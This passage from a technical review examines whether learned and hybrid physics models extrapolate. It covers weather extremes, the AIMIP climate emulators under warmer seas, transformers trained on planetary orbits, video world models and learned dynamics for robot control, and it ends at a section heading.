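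In these papers, learned models that give a mean or a median predict too few record-breaking events, so their output doesn't show the worst that could happen. Learned ensembles can assign useful probabilities to heat and cold beyond the local record, often better than those from the 2022 physics ensemble. The evidence is weaker for wind, and none of these ensemble comparisons covers extreme rain.

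Nearly all of the evidence compares full physics models with models that have no built-in physics, so it is of little use for judging hybrids. Wessel and colleagues did test a hybrid, NeuralGCM, which combines atmospheric dynamics with learned components. They found no significant difference between NeuralGCM and the physics ensemble for record temperatures in 2020 at a height of about 1.5 kilometres.

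### New here, or new everywhere?

Zhang and colleagues count any value beyond the local range as extrapolation. Van Velthoven and colleagues object that a new local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the model's training data, and that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere need not break any record. The 40°C reached in London in July 2022, for example, was a record there but would not have been one in Seville. A learned weather model trains on the whole globe and applies much the same rules everywhere, so it may already have learned how such heat develops.

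GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, according to Zhang and colleagues, possibly because the weather behind it resembled past extremes in other regions. They also discuss the most intense tropical cyclones, which learned models predict less well, often getting the track right but underestimating the strength. Forecasts from one such model, FourCastNet, improved substantially when its training data included such storms. If GraphCast succeeded in Dubai by drawing on similar weather in other regions, that can't help with a storm stronger than any in the training data. But one well-predicted rainstorm is weak evidence, and models may underestimate cyclones partly because they smooth forecasts towards the mean.

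The flood results fit the same distinction. The LSTM learned from 531 basins at once, so an extreme flow for a dry basin could be ordinary for a wet one, and the hybrid had no clear advantage in predicting such flows. It did better in the Pacific Northwest, where the rarest floods exceeded anything the LSTM could output for any basin.

A better test of extrapolation would therefore measure how far an event lies from all the weather in the training data, not only from weather in the same place. Wessel and colleagues recommend removing a type of event from the data everywhere and retraining the model to find out how much forecasts depend on similar past events. This comes closer to such a test than counting local records does. Such a test matters most for sustained warming, which can move many regions beyond their past range at once.

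## Does a physical core keep a learned climate model sound in a warmer world?

A weather forecast depends mainly on the initial state of the atmosphere. That information is lost within a few weeks, so a simulation of the following decades depends instead on slowly changing conditions, above all sea temperature. Climate researchers therefore test an atmosphere model for a warmer world by prescribing the sea temperature and raising it everywhere by the same amount, usually 2 or 4 degrees Celsius.

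Only part of this warmer world is new to a model trained on the whole globe. Water that warms from 20 to 24 degrees resembles water that exists elsewhere today. But the warmest open oceans warm from about 30 degrees to 34, and the training data contain almost nothing like that.

### Learned clouds inside the equations of motion

NeuralGCM, the hybrid that forecast record temperatures about as well as a physics ensemble, has the same form as the pendulum hybrid:

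rate of change of the atmosphere = dynamics(state) + NN(state, sea surface, sunlight).

The dynamics term is the physical core. It solves the equations of large-scale air motion, which describe how pressure differences and the Earth's rotation accelerate the air and how winds carry heat and moisture. The grid boxes are about 300 kilometres wide, too large to show a thunderstorm, so the network supplies the effects of clouds, radiation, turbulence and contact with the surface. Conventional climate models have the same division but use hand-built formulas where NeuralGCM uses a network. During training, the core and the network together make forecasts of six hours to five days, and the network learns to correct the core's errors relative to ERA5 (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2*).

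ACE2, a fully learned model, uses one network to advance the whole atmosphere six hours at a time. cBottle, also fully learned, generates a plausible snapshot of the atmosphere for given sea temperatures and a given date, without stepping forward in time.

The equations of motion will still hold in a warmer climate, which is the main reason to expect a hybrid model to extrapolate better. But sea surface temperature enters NeuralGCM through the neural network. The network must correctly calculate how much extra heat a warmer sea adds to the air before the physical core can carry the right amount around the globe. In the nerve-cell hybrid, the new condition entered through the known equation instead, and the network's inputs hardly changed.

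### Eight models over a warmer sea

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Model Intercomparison Project, compared eight learned and hybrid models from six groups. The groups trained their models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, then ran each one five times from late 1978 to 2024 with the observed sea temperatures and sea ice. They repeated the runs with the sea 2 and 4 degrees warmer. The rules excluded carbon dioxide as an input because a network can use a number that rises every year to learn the dates of past events.

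Theory and conventional models both predict that when the sea warms, the air above it warms by about the same amount and the land warms more. The table shows how the learned and hybrid models responded. Several of them need a sea temperature at every point on the globe, even on land, so the table also shows the values they were given there.

| Model | Design | Sea temperature supplied over land | Response to the warmer sea |
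|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Hybrid | None needed | Land warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | Learned, six-hour steps | Interpolated between coasts, then warmed too | Land warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Learned, daily averages | A constant, not warmed | General warming, nothing extra over land |
| ACE2.1 | Learned, six-hour steps | None needed | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |
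| cBottle | Learned, separate snapshots | A constant, not warmed | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |
| MD-1.5 | Learned, monthly steps | A constant, not warmed | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |

NeuralGCM and DLESyM came fairly close to GFDL-CM4, the conventional model in the comparison. This is only weak evidence for physical cores in general, because the comparison includes just one hybrid design and a fully learned model did about as well at the surface. The two NeuralGCM submissions count as one design because they share one underlying simulation and differ mainly in output resolution.

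DLESyM's extra warming over land may come partly from its inputs, because its land points received warmer values along with the sea. A map of land and sea encourages the network to ignore those values but does not force it to. A run with the land values left unchanged would show how much they mattered. None of the four models that received a constant over land produced the extra warming there. However, two of them warmed the land and two cooled it, and ACE2.1 cooled it without receiving such a constant. Henn and colleagues conclude that the treatment of land doesn't necessarily explain the differences. ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM are the fairest pair to compare on the treatment of land, and NeuralGCM, the hybrid, does better, though the two models differ in many other ways.

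Nobody has observed a world with a uniformly warmer sea, so model results for such a world can't be checked against observations. Conventional models are a reasonable guide to the contrast in warming between land and sea, but a poorer guide to warming higher in the atmosphere. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, found that these conventional models overestimated the warming of the upper tropical atmosphere between 1981 and 2014 by almost a factor of two.

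The decade after training, 2015 to 2024, is a milder test whose results can be checked against ERA5. The three models that cooled the land in the warming test also had the largest shortfalls here, with average land temperatures 0.85 to 1.1 degrees below ERA5. This test on real data would therefore have helped predict their more serious failures, but not those of the two ArchesWeather models, which followed the recent warming fairly well. The ArchesWeather land temperatures had also jumped abruptly at random dates between 1981 and 1994, so part of their apparent warming trend is unrelated to the sea.

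### NeuralGCM at up to 4 degrees of warming

Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, looked at NeuralGCM's response in more detail. They ran three 36-year simulations with the sea 2 and 4 degrees warmer, and 20 one-year simulations at 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees. They compared these with seven conventional models with the sea 4 degrees warmer. The table gives the global response for each degree of sea warming.

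| Simulation | Warming of the air near the surface (degrees) | Increase in rain and snow |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional models, 4 degrees | 1.05 | 3.4% |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, 2 degrees | 0.97 | 4.2% |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, 4 degrees | 0.75 | 4.1% |
| NeuralGCM, one year, 2 degrees | 0.94 | 3.8% |
| NeuralGCM, one year, 4 degrees | 0.89 | 3.7% |

Chen and colleagues average the results of the two 36-year experiments and describe the resulting 0.86 as a close match, but averaging obscures how much weaker the response per degree was with the sea 4 degrees warmer than with it 2 degrees warmer. At 4 degrees, NeuralGCM's air warmed by 3.0 degrees, compared with 4.2 in the conventional models. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak warming to NeuralGCM's lack of a proper land surface. That may well lower the response, but it doesn't obviously explain the difference between the two experiments.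 The version of NeuralGCM in AIMIP was trained on different years and seems to have done better at 4 degrees, so the result may depend on the training data as well as the design.

In the tropics, warming should increase with height, because moister air releases more heat when its vapour condenses. NeuralGCM reproduced this pattern, and its jet streams (bands of strong westerly wind) strengthened, as they should. From the surface to about 16 kilometres, its map of warming by latitude and height had a correlation of 0.62 with that of the conventional models. Including the layer above, the lower stratosphere, reduced the correlation to 0.39. In that layer, NeuralGCM cooled the tropics far too much and warmed the high latitudes too much.

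In the conventional models, both jet streams shift towards the poles by 0.38 degrees of latitude for each degree of warming. In NeuralGCM, the northern jet showed no significant shift, and the southern jet moved the wrong way, towards the equator, by 0.64 degrees. NeuralGCM also failed to weaken the large overturning circulation of the tropics.

The core computes these winds with sound equations, but the winds depend on where the air gains and loses heat, and the network determines most of that. If the heating is wrong, the winds will be wrong too, just as the pendulum's equation gave a wrong forecast when the encoder supplied the wrong frequency. Chen and colleagues suspect that the learned heating and the large-scale motion don't fit together properly in a warmer climate. The network also had little training in the stratosphere. Eleven of the model's 37 levels lie above a height of about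 16 kilometres, but the training error covered the stratosphere at only four levels.

### Does the core deserve the credit?

Chen and colleagues describe two earlier studies that used one simulation per experiment. Kochkov and colleagues, who presented NeuralGCM in 2024, found that its responses to 1 and 2 degrees of warming were plausible but that its response to 4 degrees departed from physical expectations. The newer runs largely agree, since they are much closer to the conventional models at 2 degrees than at 4. Zhang and Merlis studied 2 degrees of warming and emphasised the core's role in constraining the response. That explanation is plausible, particularly for warmth that winds carry from sea to land. But neither AIMIP nor Chen and colleagues' experiments compare NeuralGCM with an otherwise identical version without the core. That kind of comparison changed the explanation for Hamiltonian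 networks.

ACE2, which has no physical core, matched some observed warming trends better than NeuralGCM, which has one. Rucker and colleagues ran each model 37 times and compared its warming from 1981 to 2014 with ERA5. Both did well in the Arctic and in the upper tropical atmosphere. At a height of about 1.5 kilometres, ACE2 matched the trends best across the tropics and middle latitudes, while NeuralGCM warmed the tropics and the southern middle latitudes too much. ACE2 was also better at the vertical pattern of warming in the northern middle latitudes. Rucker and colleagues found this surprising because of NeuralGCM's physical core.

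This version of ACE2, unlike the one in AIMIP, received the carbon dioxide concentration as an input. When Baxter and colleagues repeated the 37 runs with that concentration held constant and the sea warming as observed, the land no longer warmed. In conventional models, by contrast, the observed sea temperatures still produce 0.60 degrees of land warming over the 34 years when carbon dioxide and the other outside influences are held at pre-industrial levels. That is two-thirds of the 0.90 degrees in the full simulations. ACE2 had therefore reproduced the trend largely from the rising carbon dioxide input, so its good match with the past is weak evidence of how it would respond to a warmer sea.

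Leaving carbon dioxide out of a model's inputs creates a different problem. Rising carbon dioxide warmed the lower atmosphere and, together with ozone loss, cooled the stratosphere. ERA5 contains both effects, so a network trained on it without carbon dioxide or ozone as inputs can learn to associate a warm sea with a cold stratosphere. Baxter and colleagues found that most of the AIMIP models cooled the stratosphere although nothing in their inputs should cause it. Chen and colleagues attribute much of NeuralGCM's false cooling at 4 degrees to this learned association. The physical core does not prevent this error because the network computes the heating and cooling from radiation.

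The clearest case of memorised data comes from cBottle. Winds high above the equator reverse direction roughly every 14 months. The atmosphere generates this cycle internally, so sea temperatures don't set its timing. The correlation between cBottle's winds and the real ones was 0.98 over the training period, but −0.1 from 2015. Because cBottle generates each snapshot separately, it can't carry a cycle forward from month to month. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it had been retrieving the stored winds that went with each pattern of sea temperatures.

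### What agreement between the models is worth

The AIMIP models disagree much more about warming than conventional models do. In Baxter and colleagues' comparison, land warmed by 0.63 to 1.06 degrees over the 34 years in 90 per cent of the conventional simulations, while the AIMIP simulations ranged from a cooling of 0.28 degrees to a warming of 1.18. Land in ERA5 warmed by 0.96 degrees, and every NeuralGCM run followed ERA5 closely. Across the comparison's measures of temperature and humidity trends, the spread among AIMIP models was two to six times that among conventional models, even though the AIMIP models had all learned from a record that contains these trends.

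On other measures the learned models agree too well. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compared five AIMIP models, including NeuralGCM, with five conventional ones. With each model's long-term average removed, the variance between models in monthly land temperature was 0.73 for the AIMIP models and 2.18 for the conventional ones. The AIMIP models probably differ less because they all learned the same seasonal cycle from ERA5.

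Neither the AIMIP models nor the conventional models were well calibrated. ERA5's monthly temperatures fell outside the AIMIP models' usual range somewhat too often, so those models would understate the risk of extremes. The conventional models had a larger error in the opposite direction, and their hottest 1 per cent of months were over a degree hotter than those of the AIMIP models.

When the sea warmed by 2 degrees, the variance between the AIMIP models roughly doubled, to 1.42. A user with no true answer to compare against could have taken this as a sign that the models were operating outside familiar conditions. But the uncertainty range for the 1.42 figure, which allows for leaving out any one model, extends down to 0.78, so a single model may account for most of the increase. That model is probably ACE2.1, because its own five runs also diverged.

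### Inputs that keep their range

A designer can also reduce the network's need to extrapolate by choosing inputs that change little as the climate warms. The standard example is humidity. At 27°C and a relative humidity of 80 per cent, a kilogram of air near sea level contains about 18 grams of water vapour. At 31°C and the same relative humidity, it contains about 22 grams. A network that takes grams of vapour as input therefore has to extrapolate in the warmest regions, whereas one that takes relative humidity receives 80 per cent in both cases. The physical knowledge is in the conversion from grams to relative humidity, which remains valid at any temperature.

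In *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025), Germain, Balogh and colleagues tested this idea, which they take from Beucler and colleagues' work on climate-invariant machine learning. They used neural networks to replace a conventional French climate model's formulas for the heating and drying caused by deep convection, the rising air in storm clouds. One network predicts whether convection occurs in a column of air, and another calculates its effects. They trained the networks on the output of those formulas in the present climate, then simulated five years with the sea 4 degrees warmer.

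The networks' results can be checked because the original formulas can also run in the warmer climate. With vapour content as the input, the typical error in the map of average rainfall rose from 0.65 millimetres a day in the present climate to 0.98 in the warmer one. Using relative humidity instead reduced the warmer-climate error to 0.85. It also reduced the error in the heat radiated to space from 5.0 to 3.7 watts per square metre, but made the pattern of reflected and absorbed sunlight less accurate. Relative humidity could solve only part of the problem because the networks still received air temperature, which goes outside its training range.

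### Changing what the network sees in training

Germain and colleagues also trained the networks on a simulated climate with the sea 4 degrees warmer. These networks did well in the warm climate and remained fairly accurate in the present one. Networks trained on the present climate lost more accuracy in the warm one, because nothing in the present climate resembles the tropics of a warmer world. The warm climate does include most present conditions, since its air outside the tropics resembles tropical air today.

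Training data for a warmer world have to come from a physical model. Its equations therefore extrapolate to the warmer climate before training begins, as the pendulum equations did for the encoder that Wehenkel and colleagues retrained on simulated pendulums. The network also inherits any errors in the physical model's simulation of the warmer climate, including those in the upper tropical atmosphere.

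Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, tried to improve a fully learned model without such data. They started from ACE2S, a newer version of ACE2 that produces a range of possible outcomes, and followed the AIMIP rule against using carbon dioxide as an input. The difficulty is probably that the current air temperature is the best predictor of the air temperature six hours later. A network can therefore score well in training while making little use of the slow warming of the sea.

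To remedy this, the researchers hid up to 20 of the 44 inputs, chosen at random, at each training step. The network still had to predict all the variables, so it could not rely on any single input. For example, when the temperature of the lowest air was missing, the network had to infer it from the sea surface and the air above. During the climate simulations, it received every input.

They also subtracted the global average surface temperature from all eleven temperature fields and gave the network that average as a separate number. If the whole world warmed by the same amount, the eleven fields would not change, and only the separate number would leave its training range. This is the same idea as using relative humidity.

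With this subtraction in both models, hiding inputs reduced the error in the warming trend during the training years from 0.06 to 0.015 degrees per decade. From 2015 to 2024, which was only slightly warmer than the training period, the trend was still too weak, but the shortfall fell by about a third, from 0.28 to 0.18 degrees per decade. However, the total water in the air drifted further from ERA5 after 2014 than it did without hidden inputs. The run with a 4-degree warmer sea, in which ACE2.1 cooled the land, would be a harder test.

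## Do large models trained only on data learn the governing law by themselves?

The learned climate models had only a few decades of one planet's weather to train on, which may explain some of their mistakes. Planetary orbits give data alone a better chance of replacing a built-in equation, because the law is short and a simulator can produce as many orbits as anyone wants. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

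F = G × m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems with one to ten planets each. A transformer predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. To turn orbits into sequences, the researchers recorded each planet's x and y coordinates at regular intervals and sorted every coordinate into one of 7,000 bins. Each bin was a token, the transformer's equivalent of a word. The network had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens.

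Its forecasts for new solar systems were very accurate. Compared with forecasts that assume a planet stays where it is, their squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead. The new systems came from the same range of masses and orbits as the training systems, so these forecasts did not test extrapolation to masses or orbits outside that range.

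Accurate forecasts of orbits don't require Newton's law. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and he could predict their positions without any formula for the force. Newton's later law explains the ellipses and also applies to other problems, such as falling objects.

### How a model extends a few new data points

Vafa and colleagues devised a test, the inductive bias probe, to find out which kind of knowledge a network has. A few data points can be extended in countless ways, and a model's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some of those ways over others. The researchers fine-tune the network (train it further) on a few examples of a new quantity, then examine how it predicts the remaining values.

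Suppose someone releases a pendulum at 60 degrees in one recording and at 30 degrees in another, and both recordings end with the pendulum at the same angle and speed. The recordings look different, but any quantity that depends only on the present state, such as the energy, is the same at the end of both. A network that relies on the state should therefore give both recordings the same value for any such quantity it learns.

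For the orbits, the state consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. Vafa and colleagues made up 100 new quantities, each a random weighted sum of these numbers, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on 100 examples of each. For any two recordings i and j, they could then calculate

gap(i, j) = average over the copies of (prediction for i − prediction for j)²

and compare it with the gap for a simple model that received the state directly. The two did not match. The transformer often gave similar values to recordings with very different states, and different values to recordings with nearly the same state.

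The researchers also tested whether the transformer could predict forces. After fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. When a simple model received the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

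Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, so the formulas may differ because the search was fitting noise. Either way, the predictions don't follow Newton's law.

### Language models and new tasks

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they gave each one a planet's coordinates at 450 points in time, along with the strength of the force at ten of those points, and asked for the strength at the rest. The prompt described a planet orbiting its sun but didn't say that the values were forces.

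In the printed example, the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). Someone who guesses the inverse-square law can multiply this by r², which is 728, to get the constant 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is 657, so the force should be 0.0212/657, or 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. One known value is therefore enough to predict the force elsewhere for anyone who thinks of the right law. The models' predictions for five solar systems were mostly poor. The test was small, and newer models have since replaced all three.

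The researchers conclude that, generally, a model can predict sequences extremely well using rules of thumb that don't carry over to new tasks. They found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal moves. But when the researchers fine-tuned them to reproduce the board, the networks often got it wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Across several kinds of network, those that scored better on the probe also tended to answer three new questions about the board more accurately.

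The probe is an imperfect guide to such transfer, however. Training on moves did not improve the transformer's probe scores, but it raised accuracy on one of the new questions (which colour has more pieces) from 75 to 96 per cent. The result also does not establish what networks could ever do. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team asked only whether models have moved from predictions to laws so far.

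### Is the probe fair?

Part of the test depended on the planet's mass, which can hardly be inferred from its orbit. A heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to accelerate, so its mass barely affects its path. The force is proportional to that mass, which the simple model received and the transformer did not. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. In the solar-system test, they also rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass no longer mattered. Finally, they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of more similar mass, where both masses affect the paths, and found another wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

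A second objection is that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but froze the transformer's weights. They fitted only a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, to the true forces. The table shows how well this and other methods predicted the force in 50 sets of orbits with parameters outside the training range.

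| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear readout of the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Fine-tuning the whole network weakened its record of the planets' speed and distance. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every planet orbits a star of the same mass. This explanation fits the solar-system test but not the larger test, in which the stars' masses ranged from half to five times the sun's.

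The frozen network evidently contains much of what one needs to calculate the force. But an average error of 25 per cent is far from Newton's law, and the formula that Internò and colleagues extracted was 1/r² plus an unexplained remainder. Finding the force inside a network also doesn't show that its forecasts come from a force law. For a short time step,

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + Δt² × acceleration.

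The first two terms continue the path in a straight line at constant speed, and the last one bends it. Any accurate forecast includes the right bend, and therefore the right acceleration, even if the forecast comes from fitting an ellipse.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the transformer received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins starts as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from examples which bins are close together. Even after 20 billion tokens, a linear readout of the bins' positions reached an R² of only 0.86, and without accurate positions a network can't calculate distances. In smaller experiments with sine waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map of their positions.

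Liu and colleagues then used plain coordinates instead of bins and added noise to the inputs during training, so that small errors would not build up in a rollout. At the best noise level, this method gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of data they tried. What the network learned depended on how many past positions it received.

| Past positions supplied | R² for reading out the force | R² for reading out the shape of the ellipse |
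|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network uses a force law, as Newton did, when it is given two positions, but fits an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it is given a hundred. The Keplerian version made more accurate long forecasts because it was less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipses over the force law. A good fit does not show which rule produced it, as the theorems on unrestricted models also imply.

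Limiting the input to two positions builds some mechanics into the network. It supplies the one-step formula above and leaves only the acceleration to learn, much like the second-order model that Gruver and colleagues tested. This works only because every star in the experiment had the same mass. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity but not its star's mass, so the same network would do badly on Vafa and colleagues' varied systems. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian version would extrapolate better to unfamiliar situations, but it would not do so for a heavier star, because its forecasts would still be based on the old mass.

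### Video generators and world models

A model trained on video has a harder task because it must first find positions and speeds in the images. Kang, Yue and colleagues (*How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, 2024) asked whether video generators learn physical rules or copy the nearest training example. They trained generators on up to 3 million simulated clips of balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. They then had each model continue new clips from the first three frames.

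A model with 310 million parameters had a velocity error of 0.012 for balls moving at constant speed when their sizes and speeds were within the training range. This is close to the 0.010 error from measuring speed in a video. When both were outside the range, the error was 0.427, even though the governing law is very simple. More data didn't reliably help. A smaller model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

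The mistakes looked like imitation of the training examples. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a generator could make a slow ball reverse mid-course. After training on red balls and blue squares, it could turn a red square into a ball, as if colour mattered more than shape. Scale did help with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight kinds of object, giving 70 possible combinations. When they raised the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60 and also added more clips, the share of implausible videos for unseen combinations fell from 67 to 10 per cent.

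These were small models and toy scenes, but tests of newer generators still find physical errors. *Apple-π* (2026) tests video models on gravity, momentum and inertia. The models generally scored lower when a clip involved several laws and the position and speed at the end of one event had to carry over into the next. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. Common quality scores can miss such errors because, as *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) points out, they measure how realistic a video looks.

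A different training objective may help. *PhysRVG* (2026) describes a generator trained with reinforcement learning, so it is rewarded for good outputs instead of only being trained to copy examples. It produced several collisions in a row in unfamiliar scenes, and pendulum motion beyond the simple set-ups in its training data. The evidence for this is sample videos, and the method's collision detector already uses Newton's second law.

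World models for agents predict what will follow from each action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three well-known designs on a simulated pendulum, a pole on a moving cart and a jointed arm. They compared each model's prediction of its later internal state with the state it computed from what actually happened. For the cart and pole, ten steps ahead, one design, TD-MPC2, scored 97 per cent when given the true positions and velocities, but only 30 per cent when given images. Adding the velocities to the images raised the score to 81 per cent.

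The controller nevertheless solved the task from images. When the researchers removed the parts trained on reward and planned with the learned dynamics alone, performance dropped sharply. Success at a task is therefore weak evidence that a model's forecasts follow the system's mechanics.

### Better extrapolation without an equation

A network's architecture can improve extrapolation even if it contains no equation of the system. Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026), in *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, trained five kinds of network to imitate numerical solvers, using at most 100 simulations per system. Their own design is a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every point of a grid. Similarly, in many physical equations the rate of change at a point depends on nearby values by the same rule everywhere. The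 only fact about the systems they built in explicitly was that opposite edges of the grid join up.

One system consisted of two reacting substances that form patterns. The networks trained on random starting states and were tested on lines and blobs, with the equation and its parameters unchanged. On data ranging from −1 to 1, the convolutional network's typical error rose only from 0.03 for familiar starting states to 0.04 for the new ones. A transformer designed for images had an error of 9 for familiar states, and 67 and 206 for the two new kinds. The transformer had already failed on familiar states, so most of this contrast is not about extrapolation. All the networks also used the same training settings, which may have suited some better than others.

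The convolutional network's small loss of accuracy is the better evidence. The network also did well on crystal defects, where it trained on crowded patterns and predicted how a few separate loops would spread. The images as a whole were new, but small patches may have resembled patches in the training data. The study did not test new parameters or new equations, where this resemblance would help less.

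### Stating a law and predicting by it

Current language models can use physical laws very well. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them when it could search the web and write and run programs. Without web search, it got 92 per cent right.

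In one of the problems, the language model must find the width of the structures that form in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. The expected solution is to set up the Navier–Stokes equations, solve them numerically and measure the result. The language model has to choose the equations and write the program, but the solver forecasts the flow. The forecast's accuracy depends on the equations and the numerical method, not on whether the language model has seen a similar flow.

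This result is therefore compatible with the orbit experiment. In Chandra and colleagues' problems, an expert had already turned a physical question into a definite calculation, whereas the transformer in the orbit experiment had never been given the law and had to produce every number itself. The three language models in the force test fall in between. Their training texts cover Newton's law, but they had to recognise that it applied to a list of unlabelled numbers.

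The two studies also used different models, about a year apart. A direct comparison would give GPT-6 Astra the same coordinates and ten forces, with and without the ability to run programs. If it succeeded only with programs, it could find the law but not use it to forecast unaided.

The distinction also affects whether a user can foresee errors. If an agent writes out an equation and runs a solver, the user can check what the equation omits, such as friction in the pendulum example, whereas a video generator's forecast comes with no equation to check.

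## Do robots and learned controllers gain from built-in dynamics?

Engineers can write down most of a robot's equation before they collect any data. For a machine made of rigid parts, it has the form

M(q)a + c(q, v) + G(q) = motor torques + contact forces.

Here q is the list of joint angles, v and a are their speeds and accelerations, and M describes how the mass is distributed. The term c contains the forces that arise because the parts rotate, and G contains the effect of gravity. For a frictionless pendulum with a motor at the pivot, M is ml², c is zero and G is mgl sin θ, where m is the mass, l is the length of the rod and g is the strength of gravity.

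The left side of the equation follows from the shapes and masses of the parts, but other effects are harder to write down. Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, that a built-in equation can do harm if it omits the main sources of error, such as friction, contacts, flexible parts or motor behaviour.

### Planning with a model

In model predictive control, a robot uses a model to choose its actions. It measures its state, predicts the results of many possible sequences of motor commands, and scores each result, for example by how closely it would follow a desired path. It carries out only the first command of the best sequence, then measures and plans again. Kotecha, Shirwatkar and Kolathaya (2026) use this method on a four-legged robot in *Data-Driven Physics Embedded Dynamics with Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning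 for Quadrupeds*. Their planner evaluates 530 short motions, shifts its search towards the best 60, and does this six times before each action.

A model's errors do more harm when a planner uses the model to search for the best action than they do in passive forecasting. Suppose 100 actions are equally good, and the model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the action with the highest score, which is on average 2.5 too high. With 10,000 actions, it is about 3.9 too high. The errors also tend to be largest far from the training data, so a planner can steer the robot towards states where the model's scores are much too high.

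The same thing happens when a policy, a network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands, trains inside a learned model. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, did this for a two-legged robot. When their model was trained on recordings of only one policy, it predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately in an accurate simulator. With the same amount of data, using recordings from 50 policies instead of one raised the resulting controller's score from 0.15 to 0.42.

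Dai and colleagues also penalised the policy for entering states where several copies of the model's output layers disagreed. On a slippery floor, the robot completed 78 per cent of simulated runs without this penalty and 94 per cent with it. A penalty ten times as strong reduced success to 60 per cent, because it discouraged any change to the policy. Lengthening the training rollouts from two seconds to 20 reduced success even more, from 94 per cent to 13 per cent.

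### What feedback can correct

Frequent measurements partly make up for a poor model. If a model ignores the load on a robot arm and gets a joint's acceleration wrong by 1 radian per second squared, its predicted angle is off by half a radian after a second, but by only 0.0002 radians after a fiftieth of a second. A controller that measures the angle 50 times a second starts each plan from the true position, so the prediction errors don't accumulate. It still applies slightly the wrong torque, however, and the arm may lag behind its intended path. Feedback is also of little use once a walking robot has fallen.

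Sensors can also supply part of the correction. *Learned Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion for Quadrotors with and without Slung Payloads* (2025) describes a drone carrying a load on a cable. A network predicts the forces that the drone's equation omits, and a second correction, based on sensor readings, compensates for the network's remaining error.

A complicated model can reduce this feedback because it slows planning. In Kotecha and colleagues' tests, planning 16 steps ahead with one physics-based network took more than 80 milliseconds, which allows at most 12 new plans a second. They reduced this to 30 milliseconds by letting the planner choose joint positions and using the equation to calculate the torques, which avoids inverting the matrix M. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) reports that drones followed the intended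 path as well using a correction with a physics-based form as they did using an unrestricted learned one, with a twentieth of the computation. Part of this reduction comes from a simpler controller.

### Motors and contacts in simulated robots

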